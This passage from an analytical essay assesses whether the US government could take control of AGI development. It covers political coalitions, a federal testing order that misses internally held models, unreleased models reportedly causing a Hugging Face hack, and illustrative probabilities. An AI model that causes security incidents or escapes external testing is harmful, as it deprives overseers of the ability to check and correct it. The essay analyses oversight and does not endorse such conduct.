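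The possible coalition is broad, but its members want different things. Lichtenberg describes hostility to AI companies on the left and among Trump's supporters, including on Steve Bannon's program *War Room*. Sanders wants the public to share in the ownership, Ackerman wants to confiscate the companies, and Trump talks about stakes mainly as good deals. None of them is asking for the kind of defense project that Aschenbrenner described. People who agree that a few billionaires have too much power might not agree on a bill that gave that power to a president.

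David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against both government equity stakes and nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Trump told TIME that regulation could put AI companies out of business. Congress can also respond to public anger with taxes or safety rules, which are easier to pass than a takeover. These obstacles make nationalization by ordinary legislation unlikely in the next couple of years, although a disaster or a war could change the politics within days.

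### Whether officials would act in time

People who expect government control usually argue that officials will act once they see that AGI could determine who is militarily dominant. On June 30 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials who believe that are unlikely to leave such models entirely to private companies. The June letter also weakens the common objection that government is too slow, since it came from one department and led Anthropic to shut down its best products the same day.

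The opposing argument is that AI is moving so fast that a company could have an AGI before anyone in government knows. Reporting from November 2026 makes this easier to believe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt the companies can release them safely, and people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

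The federal testing program could miss a model that stays inside a company. The 30 days count backward from the date when a developer plans to give a model to other trusted partners, so without such plans there is no date to count from. The developer could still volunteer the model for testing, but the order doesn't require it. In June, officials heard about the weakness in Anthropic's models from another company, after the models were already in use.

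In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers to report on their largest training runs, whether or not they planned to release the resulting models. That gave the government a better way to learn what developers were training than it has now. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

But secrecy would be far from perfect. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models have also caused security incidents outside the companies, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the debates. Intelligence agencies can hardly miss evidence like this, so officials probably know that the companies have models much stronger than their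 public ones. They may not know how strong those models are, or which training run will produce an AGI.

To lead an AGI project, even well-informed officials would have to do more than they did in June, when Commerce needed only a letter to restrict existing models. They would have to agree on a contract with the company or find a legal way to compel it, decide who is in charge, and get authority over the training, all before the model is finished. A takeover even a week later would not count, so the short time available is a much stronger reason to doubt that the government will lead the *first* project than to doubt that it will end up with an AGI.

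The chance of government control could depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. To take control, officials must learn about the project in time, decide to take charge of it, and succeed before the work is done. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 60%, 40% and 60%, each assuming the previous ones happened. The chance of control is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 14%. If slower progress raised the first and last to 90%, it would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 32%. Two people who agree about what officials want could therefore make very different forecasts because one expects AGI sooner.

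The companies may give officials more time by slowing down. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Altman has drawn attention to his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of one model to improve security.

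A pause in training would give the government more time to learn what the companies have and to negotiate a role. Pausing only releases would have the opposite effect, because the companies' internal models would keep improving while the models that officials, customers and outside researchers could examine stayed the same.
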